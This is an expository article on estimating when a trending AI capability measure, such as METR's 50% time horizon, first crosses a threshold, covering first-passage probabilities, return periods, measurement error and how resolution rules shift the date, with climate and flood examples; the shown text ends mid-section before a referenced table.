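# Forecasting when a rising measure of AI capability will first cross a threshold

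## The question, the series and the terms

Forecasts of AI capability often estimate the date when a measured quantity will first reach a chosen level. A typical question is when an AI system will first have a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. So the question is roughly when some system will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a professional a month. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates the 2019–2025 trend to a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

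The date when a measure first crosses a threshold depends on both its trend line and how measurements scatter around that line. One unusually high result can bring the date forward, and a period of slow progress can delay it. The size of the effect depends on whether these deviations persist.

### Two series of AI capability

The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which gives AI systems a suite of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the record of successes and failures:

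probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) generalize this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If p(t) is the chance that a system completes a task of human length t, the q-time horizon is p⁻¹(q), the length at which that chance has dropped to q. The choice of q matters a good deal, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian stress that a horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity.

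GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, from early 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time over that period, the time in which the trend of a quantity doubles, at 207 days. The horizon has since doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The original plot ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the plot, lists that system's horizon as 16 hours or more, with a warning that the tasks then in use could not reliably measure anything longer. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It adds far longer tasks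 and more open-ended ones, so the 16-hour figure applies to the older suite.

The other series is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one scale, so models remain comparable after any single benchmark has saturated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, anchors the scale at 130 points, and GPT-5, from August 2025, anchors it at 150. A point has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the trade-off for combining so many tests, since METR's horizon has a unit anyone can understand but uses only one suite of tasks.

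Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, gives it 167 points. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two later models topped the index by November, though neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real work tasks. The record score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's estimate. At that pace, the score would go from 167 in September 2026 to 180 in about eleven months. The line does not extend far back, because Epoch AI also finds that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024.

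A frontier series lists the best score so far at each date. It can only rise or stay level, while the scores of successive models can also fall.

### Threshold, exceedance and first passage

Write Xₜ for the value of the series at time t and c for the threshold, the fixed level whose first crossing the forecaster wants to date. An exceedance is any observation at or above the threshold, Xₜ ≥ c. The first-passage date is the time of the earliest exceedance:

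T = min{t : Xₜ ≥ c}

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses essentially this definition for the arrival of artificial general intelligence and of superintelligence, which he places at 0.50 and 0.80 on a capability scale that ends at 1. He calls these values illustrative. His equations contain no randomness, so each scenario yields a single date for each threshold. A measured series does contain randomness, so T is random, and a full forecast of T gives a probability for every possible date.

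The exceedance probability is the chance that the observation at one given time is at or above the threshold, P(Xₜ ≥ c). People easily confuse it with the chance that the first crossing has happened by that time, P(T ≤ t). Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that next December's measurement will be above 167 hours. The chance that some measurement passes 167 hours by next December is at least 20% and may be much higher, because an earlier measurement could also pass it. A series can also cross the threshold, drop back and cross again, but T is the time of the first crossing only.

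### Trend, deviation and logarithms

Any such series splits into a trend and a deviation from it:

Xₜ = mₜ + eₜ

The trend mₜ is the smooth part that a forecaster extends into the future. The deviation eₜ is the remainder, which averages zero. The trend-crossing date is the time when the trend alone reaches the threshold. Most quoted dates are trend-crossing dates.

Time horizons grow exponentially, so their logarithm grows linearly. A quantity that starts at H₀ and doubles every d months follows H₀ · 2^(t/d), and its base-2 logarithm is log₂H₀ + t/d, a straight line that rises one unit per doubling. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. On an ordinary axis GPT-2's value would be too small to see next to o3's, but on a logarithmic axis both are visible and the systems between them fall near a line. Distances from the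 trend on a logarithmic axis represent ratios, so an observation half a doubling above the trend is 1.41 times the trend value, whether the trend is at ten minutes or ten hours. The Epoch index can be used without taking its logarithm because its recent trend is already straight.

Equal steps on the logarithmic axis need not be equally hard, though. When Nguyen and Fithian let the difficulty of METR's tasks depend more flexibly on how long they take humans, they found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. This growth is an empirical regularity, since the horizon estimates don't use release dates, and the only evidence that it will continue is the past trend.

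### The running example

The examples for all the methods use the same round numbers. The trend in the 50% time horizon is at 16 hours today and doubles every 4 months, or 0.25 doublings a month. The threshold is 167 hours. The gap is log₂(167/16) = 3.38 doublings, so the trend-crossing date is 3.38 / 0.25 = 13.5 months from now.

One observation arrives each month, starting a month from now. The deviations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so about two thirds of the observations fall between 0.71 and 1.41 times the trend. These values are illustrative. The starting level and the doubling time are close to METR's recent figures, but the monthly interval and the size of the scatter were chosen to simplify the calculation.

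The monthly spacing of the series shifts the answer slightly. The trend reaches 128 hours at month 12, 152 at month 13 and 181 at month 14, so a series with no scatter would first exceed the threshold at month 14, half a month after the trend line crosses it. Scatter has a larger effect. At month 12 the trend is still 0.38 doublings, or 0.77 standard deviations, below the threshold. A normal deviation is at least that large in the upward direction 22% of the time, so the exceedance probability for month 12 is 22%.

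### Deviations that vanish and shocks that stay

Two series can share a trend and look equally noisy over a few months, yet have quite different first-passage dates because the effect of a surprise lasts longer in one than in the other.

Independent deviations are departures from the trend that do not carry over from one observation to the next. If the model tested in March suits the test tasks unusually well, March's value will be high, but this has no effect on April's deviation. The spread around the trend is as wide in the second year as in the first month.

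Accumulating shocks are random changes that stay in the series for good. Suppose that in March a laboratory finds a better way to train its models. March's value is high, and every later value builds on it, because nobody forgets the method. The simplest model of this sort is a random walk with drift:

Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁ + b + uₜ

Each month the series changes from its previous value by the usual step b plus a new shock uₜ. If the shocks are independent, the spread of its possible values grows with the square root of time, so it is four times as wide after 16 months as after one.

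The distinction affects how a forecaster should use the latest data point. In the running example, an observation might be half a doubling above the trend. If deviations are independent and the trend is known, the forecast for later months does not change. If shocks accumulate, every later value is half a doubling higher than it would have been, and at 0.25 doublings a month the expected crossing comes two months earlier.

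Real progress in AI probably contains some of both. Part of the measurement error is also common to all the systems tested. This shared error shifts the whole line up or down but barely changes its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) fits this pattern, since doubling times moved by less than 10% in every reanalysis, while the horizons themselves were less robust.

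### The average path and the average date

A forecaster who is asked for a single date can average over the possible futures in two ways, which generally give different answers. The first is to average the paths and find when the average path crosses the threshold. The second is to find when each path crosses it and average those dates.

Weather forecasting offers a clean statement of the difference. The error of a weather forecast grows with time, and past some threshold the forecast is useless. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2025), in *Forecast error growth*, model that error as a random process v(t) with threshold v_c and write down both summaries, with E for the average over all paths:

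- the date for the average path: min{t : E[v(t)] > v_c}
- the average of the path dates: E[min{t : v(t) > v_c}]

The symbols are the same and only the order of operations changes. Finding a first crossing is not a linear operation, so averaging before it can give a different result from averaging after it.

A coin-toss version of the running example shows this. Each month's observation is half a doubling above the trend if the coin lands heads and half a doubling below if it lands tails. The average path is the trend, which is first above the threshold at month 14. Before month 12, an observation is below the threshold even with heads. From month 12 to month 15 it is above the threshold only with heads, and at month 16 it is above with either result. So half of all paths first cross at month 12, a quarter at month 13, an eighth at month 14, and a sixteenth each at months 15 and 16. The average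 of these dates is 12.9 months, about a month earlier than the date for the average path. The average date is earlier because a single high observation is enough for a first crossing, whereas high and low deviations cancel in the average path.

The average crossing date can also be later than the date when the average path crosses. In a version without the coin, the pace is uncertain, and the horizon is equally likely to grow by 0.375 or 0.125 doublings a month. The average path still grows by 0.25 and crosses after 13.5 months. The fast path crosses after 9 months and the slow one after 27, which average to 18, because the slow path delays the crossing by 13.5 months while the fast path advances it by only 4.5. Bach and colleagues saw a similar skew in simulations of their own model, where first-passage times tended to have a long tail towards late dates. When the distribution is this skewed,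 the average date can be well after the date by which half of the paths have crossed, so a forecaster who publishes one number ought to say which it is.

It also matters whether averages are taken in hours or in doublings. In the running example, the average of the observations in hours lies about 6% above the trend, because a deviation of half a doubling upward adds more hours than the same deviation downward removes. The average path in hours therefore crosses the threshold a third of a month before the average path in doublings. When shocks accumulate, this gap widens over time. In the simplest case of Bach and colleagues' model, the average error grows at a rate α, while the logarithm of the error drifts upward at only α − σ²/2, where σ here measures the strength of the noise. The running example uses averages in doublings, so its average path coincides with its trend line.

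### Three routes to a date

A forecaster can model how the probability of exceeding a threshold changes over time, usually with a nonstationary extreme-value model, which is a distribution of maxima or exceedances whose parameters change with time. Flood engineers have long used return periods, the expected wait until a level is exceeded. If the chance of an exceedance is the same every year, the return period is one divided by that chance, so a 1% chance each year means an expected wait of 100 years. This rule doesn't hold when there is a trend, because the chance changes from year to year, and the forecaster has to combine the changing chances into a distribution for the first crossing.

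First-passage methods model how the series moves from one observation to the next, then calculate when it first reaches the threshold, either by formula or by simulating many paths. They suit series in which shocks accumulate, because later values then depend on the level already reached.

The remaining approach is detrending, which means subtracting an estimated trend, analysing what is left as though its behaviour never changed, and adding the trend back to get a date. This is convenient because most standard statistical methods assume a series without a trend, but it can bias the date if the fitted trend includes some of the random variation that drives the first crossing.

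## Deciding what counts as the first crossing

All three ways of forecasting the date need a rule for when a crossing has happened. "AI reaches a time horizon of one working month" leaves open whether one measurement is enough, whose system counts, whether the system has to be public and how reliably it must succeed. Each choice can move the date by months. In the running example, the horizon doubles every four months, so a choice that halves the measured horizon delays the crossing by four months.

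### One warm year or twenty

The rule for counting a first crossing can change its date, as the 1.5 °C warming limit shows. Under the Paris Agreement, countries try to limit warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The UN's climate panel assesses warming over 20 years, because a single year can be unusually warm for natural reasons such as an El Niño. The first calendar year above the limit was 2024, at 1.55 °C. In two papers in *Nature Climate Change* in February 2025, researchers examined what a first year above the limit implies for the long-term average.

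Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025), in *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within…*, define two dates. The single-year date is the first year at or above 1.5 °C. The 20-year date is the first year of the earliest 20-year window whose average is at or above 1.5 °C. The paper treats the warming level itself as reached at the window's midpoint, ten years later, and nobody can confirm the average from observations until the window ends.

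In past temperature records, the first year above each warming level from 0.6 to 1.0 °C fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached that level. Bevacqua and colleagues used climate models that reproduce recent warming to check whether the same holds for 1.5 °C. It did in all 26 models under the scenario closest to current policies, and in about three quarters of models under strong emission cuts.

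The result depends on how large the scatter is compared with the trend. Simulations show this, using 20,000 series for each combination of trend and scatter, with normal deviations around a rising mean, as in the running example. Recent warming has been 0.026 °C a year and the scatter is 0.084 °C, so one standard deviation equals about three years of warming. For the first crossing to come before the window opens, it would have to be about ten years ahead of the trend, in a year about 0.25 °C, or three standard deviations, above the trend line. When the trend is weak, a single warm year can easily come that early. If warming slowed to 0.005 °C a year after the first crossing, the chance that the crossing lies inside the window would fall to about 50%.

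In the same kind of model, with the observed trend and scatter, the first single year to reach 1.5 °C comes on average about two years before the trend line does. The 20-year window then takes roughly another decade to finish. Climate Analytics' *Reaching the Paris Agreement’s 1.5°C limit* (2025) likewise says that judging from recent records whether the world has reached the limit requires looking at least a decade ahead.

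Alex Cannon of Environment and Climate Change Canada, who wrote the other paper, studied the run of 12 consecutive months at or above 1.5 °C that ended in June 2024. Eos' *We're about to reach the Paris Agreement limit if we haven't already* reports that he found a 76% chance under the current-policy scenario, while Bevacqua and colleagues found more than 99%. The two figures are probably the chances of different events. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* describes Cannon's 76% as the chance that long-term warming has already reached 1.5 °C, which happens about ten years after the window opens. Cannon also told Eos that in most models long-term warming passes the limit before such a run of months occurs. But Eos presents his result as the chance of being inside the window, which is what Bevacqua and colleagues estimated.

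Averaging over other lengths of time gives other crossing dates. The average for the three years from 2023 to 2025 was above 1.5 °C, according to Global Government Forum's *Global warming could breach 1.5°C more than a decade earlier than predicted* (2026). *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* projects that the 21-year running average will pass 1.5 °C in 2035, with a range from 2031 to 2040. The length of the average also changes the probability of a crossing within a fixed period. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, cites a 91% chance that at least one year from 2026 to 2030 exceeds 1.5 °C and a 75% chance that the five-year mean does.

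### Single and sustained crossings of a time horizon

In the running example, the first single observation at or above 167 hours comes after 13.0 months on average. Requiring two such observations in a row raises that to 15.3 months. A 12-month average, taken in doublings, reaches the threshold around month 19, when it covers months 8 to 19. The crossing date can then vary by 11 months, depending on whether the forecaster dates that average by its first month (month 8), its midpoint (month 13.5, which is the trend-crossing date) or its last month (month 19).

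Counting a single crossing is sensible when the question is whether a capability exists, since a laboratory can run the same system again. If much of the scatter in scores is measurement error, requiring a sustained crossing is safer, but the requirement has to apply to the scores of successive systems. A frontier series records the best score so far and can't fall, so requiring it to stay above the threshold for six months makes the date six months later without filtering out any errors.

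### Whose system, and at what stage

The date of the first crossing can depend on whether the question is about the best system or a typical leading one, because the best can be well ahead of the next. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. If horizons double every four months, a system with half the leader's horizon is four months behind, so a question about a typical leading system could resolve about four months later than one about the best.

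The date also depends on whether a system counts when it exists, when it is released or when its result is published. A laboratory might have a system that crosses the threshold three months before releasing it, so a question about existence would resolve three months before one about release. Outsiders may not learn the earlier date until much later, if at all. Publication adds another delay, because METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and publishes a horizon only once the model is public. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but METR added it to its record on 4 February 2026. METR also skips some models, so the first published crossing may belong to a later system than the first real one. After its May 2026 update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

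AI companies' own thresholds are harder still to use in a forecast. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that companies often rely on internal tests, which outsiders cannot check. Companies also define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber capability depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect from it. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds with a shared measurement procedure.

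### Measurement error and the highest reading

A noisy estimate can cross a threshold before the true value does. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a span of 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months at a four-month doubling time. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee quotes is wider, from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings or 15 months. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviations are about 0.7 and 0.95 doublings, both larger than the 0.5 doublings in the running example.

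If all the scatter in the running example is measurement error, and the true horizon follows the trend exactly, the first measured crossing comes before the true horizon reaches the threshold in 60% of cases. If the errors are twice as large, the average measured crossing comes at 10.8 months instead of 13.0.

Question writers can guard against this by requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to reach the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the lower end is 0.98 doublings below the estimate, so this rule delays the crossing date by about four months.

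Choosing the highest of several readings also tends to make the crossing date too early. Suppose five laboratories release equally capable systems in the same month, and METR measures each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5 doublings. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest reading will be about 0.58 doublings too high on average. This is a factor of 1.5, or 2.3 months of progress. If all five systems had true horizons of 112 hours, the highest reading would be about 167 hours. With ten systems, the excess is 0.77 doublings, or 3.1 months.

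A frontier series keeps a lucky reading until a higher one replaces it. Measuring the top system again, on fresh tasks where possible, and counting only the new result corrects this. The new error didn't affect which system was chosen, so it isn't biased upward. Errors common to all systems, such as wrong estimates of how long the tasks take humans, don't affect which system scores highest, but they remain if the second measurement uses the same estimates.

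### Where the test suite ends

Measurement error grows near the top of a test suite. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that a system solves and tasks that it fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had enlarged the suite that January from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for recent models, but even the larger suite was reliable only up to 16 hours.

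The longest tasks in that suite take a person about 30 hours, so a horizon of 167 hours is 2.5 doublings beyond any of them. An estimate that high would come from extending the fitted curve past all the data. A forecast of the first *published* 167-hour horizon is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will build tasks of that length and measure how long people take on them. METR's November 2026 round includes much longer tasks, but a new suite can itself bring a crossing forward or delay it.

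It's also unclear how well the concept of a time horizon works for such long tasks. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff guesses that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026 if anyone could measure them, but questions whether the concept still makes sense for several weeks of work. A month of work can often be split among several people, while a one-hour debugging job hardly can.

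### Equal steps in time and in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 AI systems and 228 METR tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Their first model replaced the straight line with a flexible rising curve shared by all the systems. In a second model, they also gave each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on its length and family, and allowed repeated runs of a task to have correlated results. They tested the models by predicting results for task families left out of the fit. Both models scored better than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures, although the advantage was too small to establish for most individual systems.

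Much of the improvement came from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. This matters most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The date when AI first reached a ten-minute horizon is therefore rather uncertain, even in hindsight. The three success curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems.

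For a 167-hour threshold, the important part of the curve lies beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for it to stay straight there. If it did, and underlying ability kept improving at its present rate, the crossing would take 13.5 months. It would take 6.8 months if difficulty rose half as fast per doubling of task length between 16 and 167 hours, and 27 months if it rose twice as fast.

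A forecaster could avoid this problem by setting the threshold on the second model's ability scale. After rescaling, the ability scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the model's own horizon estimates do. However, a threshold on this scale has no natural unit.

### When evaluators can't afford the long tasks

Long tasks are expensive to run, so an evaluator with a limited budget may leave them out. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how this affects the detection of a crossing. The simulated horizon doubles about every seven months and is evaluated every three months from 2025 to 2030. A full evaluation covers tasks that the system solves anywhere from 90% to 10% of the time. When money is short, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. Bova estimated from METR's data that a task twice as long costs about twice as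 much to run. Because costs rise this steeply, half the budget for a full evaluation still covers all but roughly the last doubling of task length.

Bova compared two estimators of capability:

- The logistic estimator fits METR's success curve and checks whether the 50% horizon has reached 2²⁰ seconds, or 291 hours.
- The weighted score adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, with more weight for harder levels, and checks whether the total has reached the score of a system with that horizon.

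With the logistic estimator, the detection rate rose steeply around the threshold even on a small budget. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. On smaller budgets it detected the crossing late, and the share of runs that had not detected it by 2030 grew as the budget shrank. When the hardest tasks are missing, a system cannot earn their points, but a fitted curve can still extrapolate from the easier tasks.

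The simulation somewhat favours the logistic estimator because Bova generated the successes and failures from a logistic curve. Real success rates on the missing tasks may not follow the curve fitted to the easier ones. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is one such departure.

### Half the time or four times in five

The required reliability can change the date as much as any other choice. An 80% horizon that is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon is 2.0 to 2.6 doublings behind it. If both grow at the same pace, as METR's similar trends for the two suggest, the 80% horizon will reach 167 hours between 8 and 10 months after the 50% horizon does.

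Higher levels of reliability depend heavily on the shape of the success curve. For the logistic curve, the horizon at reliability q follows from the 50% horizon h and the steepness β:

h_q = h · ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

At 80%, this shortens the horizon by a factor of 4^(1/β), which Zhao (2026) also derives in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Other researchers have used survival curves, in which failure can happen at any point during a task. The simplest has a constant chance of failure per minute of human work. Weibull curves let this chance change as the task goes on, and it falls if the shape parameter is below 1. Zhao cites fitted values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The table compares four curves with the same 50% horizon and shows how much later than 13.5 months the trend crosses the threshold with each.

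| Success curve | 80% horizon | Delay | 99% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.1 times shorter | 7 months | 69 times shorter | 24 months |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 4 times shorter | 8 months | 99 times shorter | 27 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 5.7 times shorter | 10 months | 312 times shorter | 33 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 6.6 times shorter | 11 months | 1,160 times shorter | 41 months |

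The curves differ by about 4 months at 80% reliability and by about 16 months at 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Zhao shows that a falling Weibull success curve alone cannot establish that AI systems become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. A mix of easy and hard tasks of the same length can produce the same curve even if the chance of failure within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, but using it requires assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data.

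The reliability figure itself needs a definition. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Because tasks of the same length can differ this much in difficulty for a model, "80% reliability" could mean success on 80% of tasks of a given length, or an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length. Jonas Moss, whose analysis Zhao summarises, found that the choice between these definitions changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, which is 13 months in the running example. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis Zhao also cites, requires four runs of the same task all to succeed, which makes the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter and delays the crossing by about five months.

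The crossing date also depends on the kind of task. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude shifts the date by 13 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If he is right, adding a fixed delay to the date for benchmark tasks won't give the date for real work, because the gap between them keeps growing.

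### A checklist for a resolvable question

A question about a first crossing should settle these points before anyone calculates a date:

1. Name the series, its publisher and the version of the test suite, and say what happens if the publisher revises or replaces it.
2. Give the threshold with its unit, the kind of task and the required reliability, including whether that reliability applies across tasks or to repeated runs of one task.
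3. Check that the suite contains tasks on both sides of the threshold.
4. Say whether one result is enough. For an average, give its length and say whether its start, midpoint or end sets the date.
5. Say which systems count and whether they must be public.
6. Choose between the system's release date and the date of the published measurement.
7. Say whether the point estimate or the lower end of its interval must reach the threshold, and whether a record needs a second measurement.

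For the running example, the question could read: "On what date will METR first publish a 50% time horizon with a point estimate of at least 167 hours for any publicly released AI system, using a suite of software tasks that includes some longer than 167 hours?" The question would also need a closing date and a rule for resolving it if METR stops publishing time horizons.

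## Computing the date when deviations from the trend are independent

If deviations from the trend are independent, a forecaster can use the trend, the threshold and the distribution of the deviations to calculate the probability of each possible crossing date. The calculation has two steps and fits in a small spreadsheet.

### From the trend to a date

The first step is to find each observation's exceedance probability, which is the probability that it reaches the threshold. An observation Xₜ reaches the threshold c exactly when its deviation eₜ from the trend mₜ is at least c − mₜ. A rising series therefore first reaches a fixed threshold at the same time as its deviations, which have no trend, first reach a falling one. Sande (2024), in *Ergodic Estimation and Model Assessment for Dynamic Exceedance Times*, proves a general version of this equivalence and uses it to estimate waiting times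 from data.

Let s be the standard deviation of the deviations, and let F be the cumulative distribution of a deviation measured in units of s. The exceedance probability at time t is

pₜ = 1 − F((c − mₜ)/s)

In the running example F is the normal distribution and s is 0.5 doublings.

The second step turns these probabilities into a distribution for the first crossing. For the first crossing to come at time t, every earlier observation has to miss the threshold and the one at t has to reach it. Because the deviations are independent, the forecaster can multiply the probabilities:

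P(T = t) = pₜ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ₋₁)

The chance that the crossing has happened by time t is one minus the chance that every observation so far has missed:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)

The chance that no observation has reached 167 hours by the end of month 11 is 85%, and the exceedance probability for month 12 is 22%. Multiplying them gives a 19% chance that the first crossing comes in month 12. The table shows the same calculation for the months in which a first crossing is reasonably likely. The total chance of a crossing before month 8 is below 0.1%.

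| Month | Trend (hours) | Exceedance probability | First crossing in this month | Crossing by this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 76 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 91 | 3.9% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 11 | 108 | 10% | 9.7% | 15% |
| 12 | 128 | 22% | 19% | 34% |
| 13 | 152 | 39% | 26% | 60% |
| 14 | 181 | 59% | 24% | 84% |
| 15 | 215 | 77% | 13% | 96% |
| 16 | 256 | 89% | 3.4% | 99.6% |

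The trend line crosses the threshold at 13.5 months, but there is a 60% chance that the measure first crosses it by month 13, which is the median date of the first crossing. The probability that the first crossing falls in months 11 to 15 is 91%. At month 14, the probability that the measure is above the threshold is 59%, while the probability that it has crossed at least once by then is 84%.

These calculations assume that the deviations are independent. If high months tend to follow high months, we can't just multiply the monthly probabilities, and the average wait depends on how strongly the deviations are correlated, as Volpi (2015) notes for floods and droughts. Forecasting such a series usually requires simulating whole paths.

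Deviations in a frontier series, which tracks the best score so far, are also not independent. But the series first reaches the threshold when a system's score does, so the first-passage date is the same for both. The forecaster should therefore estimate the trend and scatter from the scores of successive systems, and can use the resulting date for the frontier series.

### The ordinary return period as a special case

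If the trend is flat, every pₜ has the same value p, and the product formula becomes

P(T = t) = p(1 − p)^(t−1)

This is the geometric distribution, which also describes the number of die rolls needed to get the first six. Its average is 1/p, because the average of any waiting time counted in whole steps is the sum of the chances of still waiting after 0, 1, 2, … steps. Here that sum is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p. This average is the ordinary return period. As Calvani and Perona (2026) point out in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, it assumes independent events that all come from one unchanging distribution.

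Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk for Nonstationary Hydrologic Extreme Events*, gave flood engineers a single framework for exceedance probabilities that change from year to year. They extended the geometric distribution to allow for these changes and used it to redefine the return period and the risk to a structure over its planned life. In the notation here, the return period is the average of T, and the risk over n years is P(T ≤ n). TU Delft's lecture notes in *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* give the same product formula.

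The average no longer reduces to 1/p, but the sum over waiting chances still works:

E[T] = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

*Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier, 2025) credits this form to the statistician Dan Cooley. This form is easier to compute than the textbook average because each term is the previous one multiplied by a single new factor. In the running example, it gives 13.0 months.

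The ordinary return period, 1/p, is badly wrong here. With the trend at 16 hours today, the 167-hour threshold is 6.8 standard deviations away, and the return period is about 13 billion years. A year later, the same formula gives 4.5 months. A simpler calculation can be adequate when the trend is weak, and Calvani and Perona derive how weak it must be by limiting how much the return period may change over a given time. For the best parameter values they tested, the error was about 5% compared with the full calculation. The trend in the running example is far too strong for the simpler calculation.

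### Why the answer depends on the starting date

If the exceedance probability p is constant, the expected wait is the same whenever the clock starts. Someone who has rolled a die twenty times without a six still expects to need six more rolls. With a rising trend, p is higher after a later start, so the expected wait is shorter. In the running example, the expected wait is 3.2 months if nothing has crossed by month 10, and 1.9 months if nothing has crossed by month 12. The expected crossing date still moves later, from month 13.0 to 13.2 and then 13.9, because early crossings have been ruled out. A nonstationary return period is therefore incomplete without a starting date.

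Dell'Aira and colleagues illustrate the effect with two artificial flood series whose distributions change over 15 years. The expected wait is shorter than the starting conditions imply when exceedances become more frequent, and longer when they become less frequent. The effect is largest for the rarest floods because, as with a distant capability threshold, the distribution has more time to change before they occur.

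Hydrologists also do the reverse: they start with a number of years and calculate a "return level", the height that a flood should reach about once in that time. Shin, Shin and Park (2025), in *Building nonstationary extreme value model using L-moments*, explain that this term has no unique definition when there is a trend. The return level can be defined from the distribution in a single year, as the level for which the expected number of exceedances over the period is one, or as the level whose expected time of first crossing is the end of the period. The last two definitions can give different dates as well as different levels. In the running example, the expected number of exceedances reaches one in month 14, a month after the expected first crossing, because some paths exceed the threshold several times and raise the count while others have not exceeded it at all.

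### The same noise on a flatter trend

If the horizon doubles every 40 months instead of every 4, and everything else stays the same, the trend is a tenth as steep and reaches 167 hours after 135 months. The median first crossing comes more than two years earlier, at month 107, when the trend is at only 102 hours and the exceedance probability for any one month is about 8%. The central 80% of the distribution runs from month 92 to month 118, so even a first crossing at the late end of that range comes about 17 months before the trend crossing. The first crossing comes before the trend crossing in more than 99.9% of cases, compared with 60% when the horizon doubles every 4 months.

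The difference arises because a slower trend stays near the threshold for longer, so more observations could cross it early. In the original example, the trend takes four months to rise through the last two standard deviations below the threshold. At a tenth of the slope, it takes 40 months, which allows 40 monthly observations in that range instead of four.

So a forecaster needs to know how large the slope is relative to the noise. This slope-to-noise ratio is b/s, where b is the trend's rise per observation and s is the standard deviation of the noise. It is 0.5 in the running example and 0.05 in the flatter version. The forecaster can compute every pₜ from this ratio and the number of observations until the trend crossing, whatever the units.

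The ratio also changes with the spacing of the observations. The table keeps the standard deviation at 0.5 doublings throughout.

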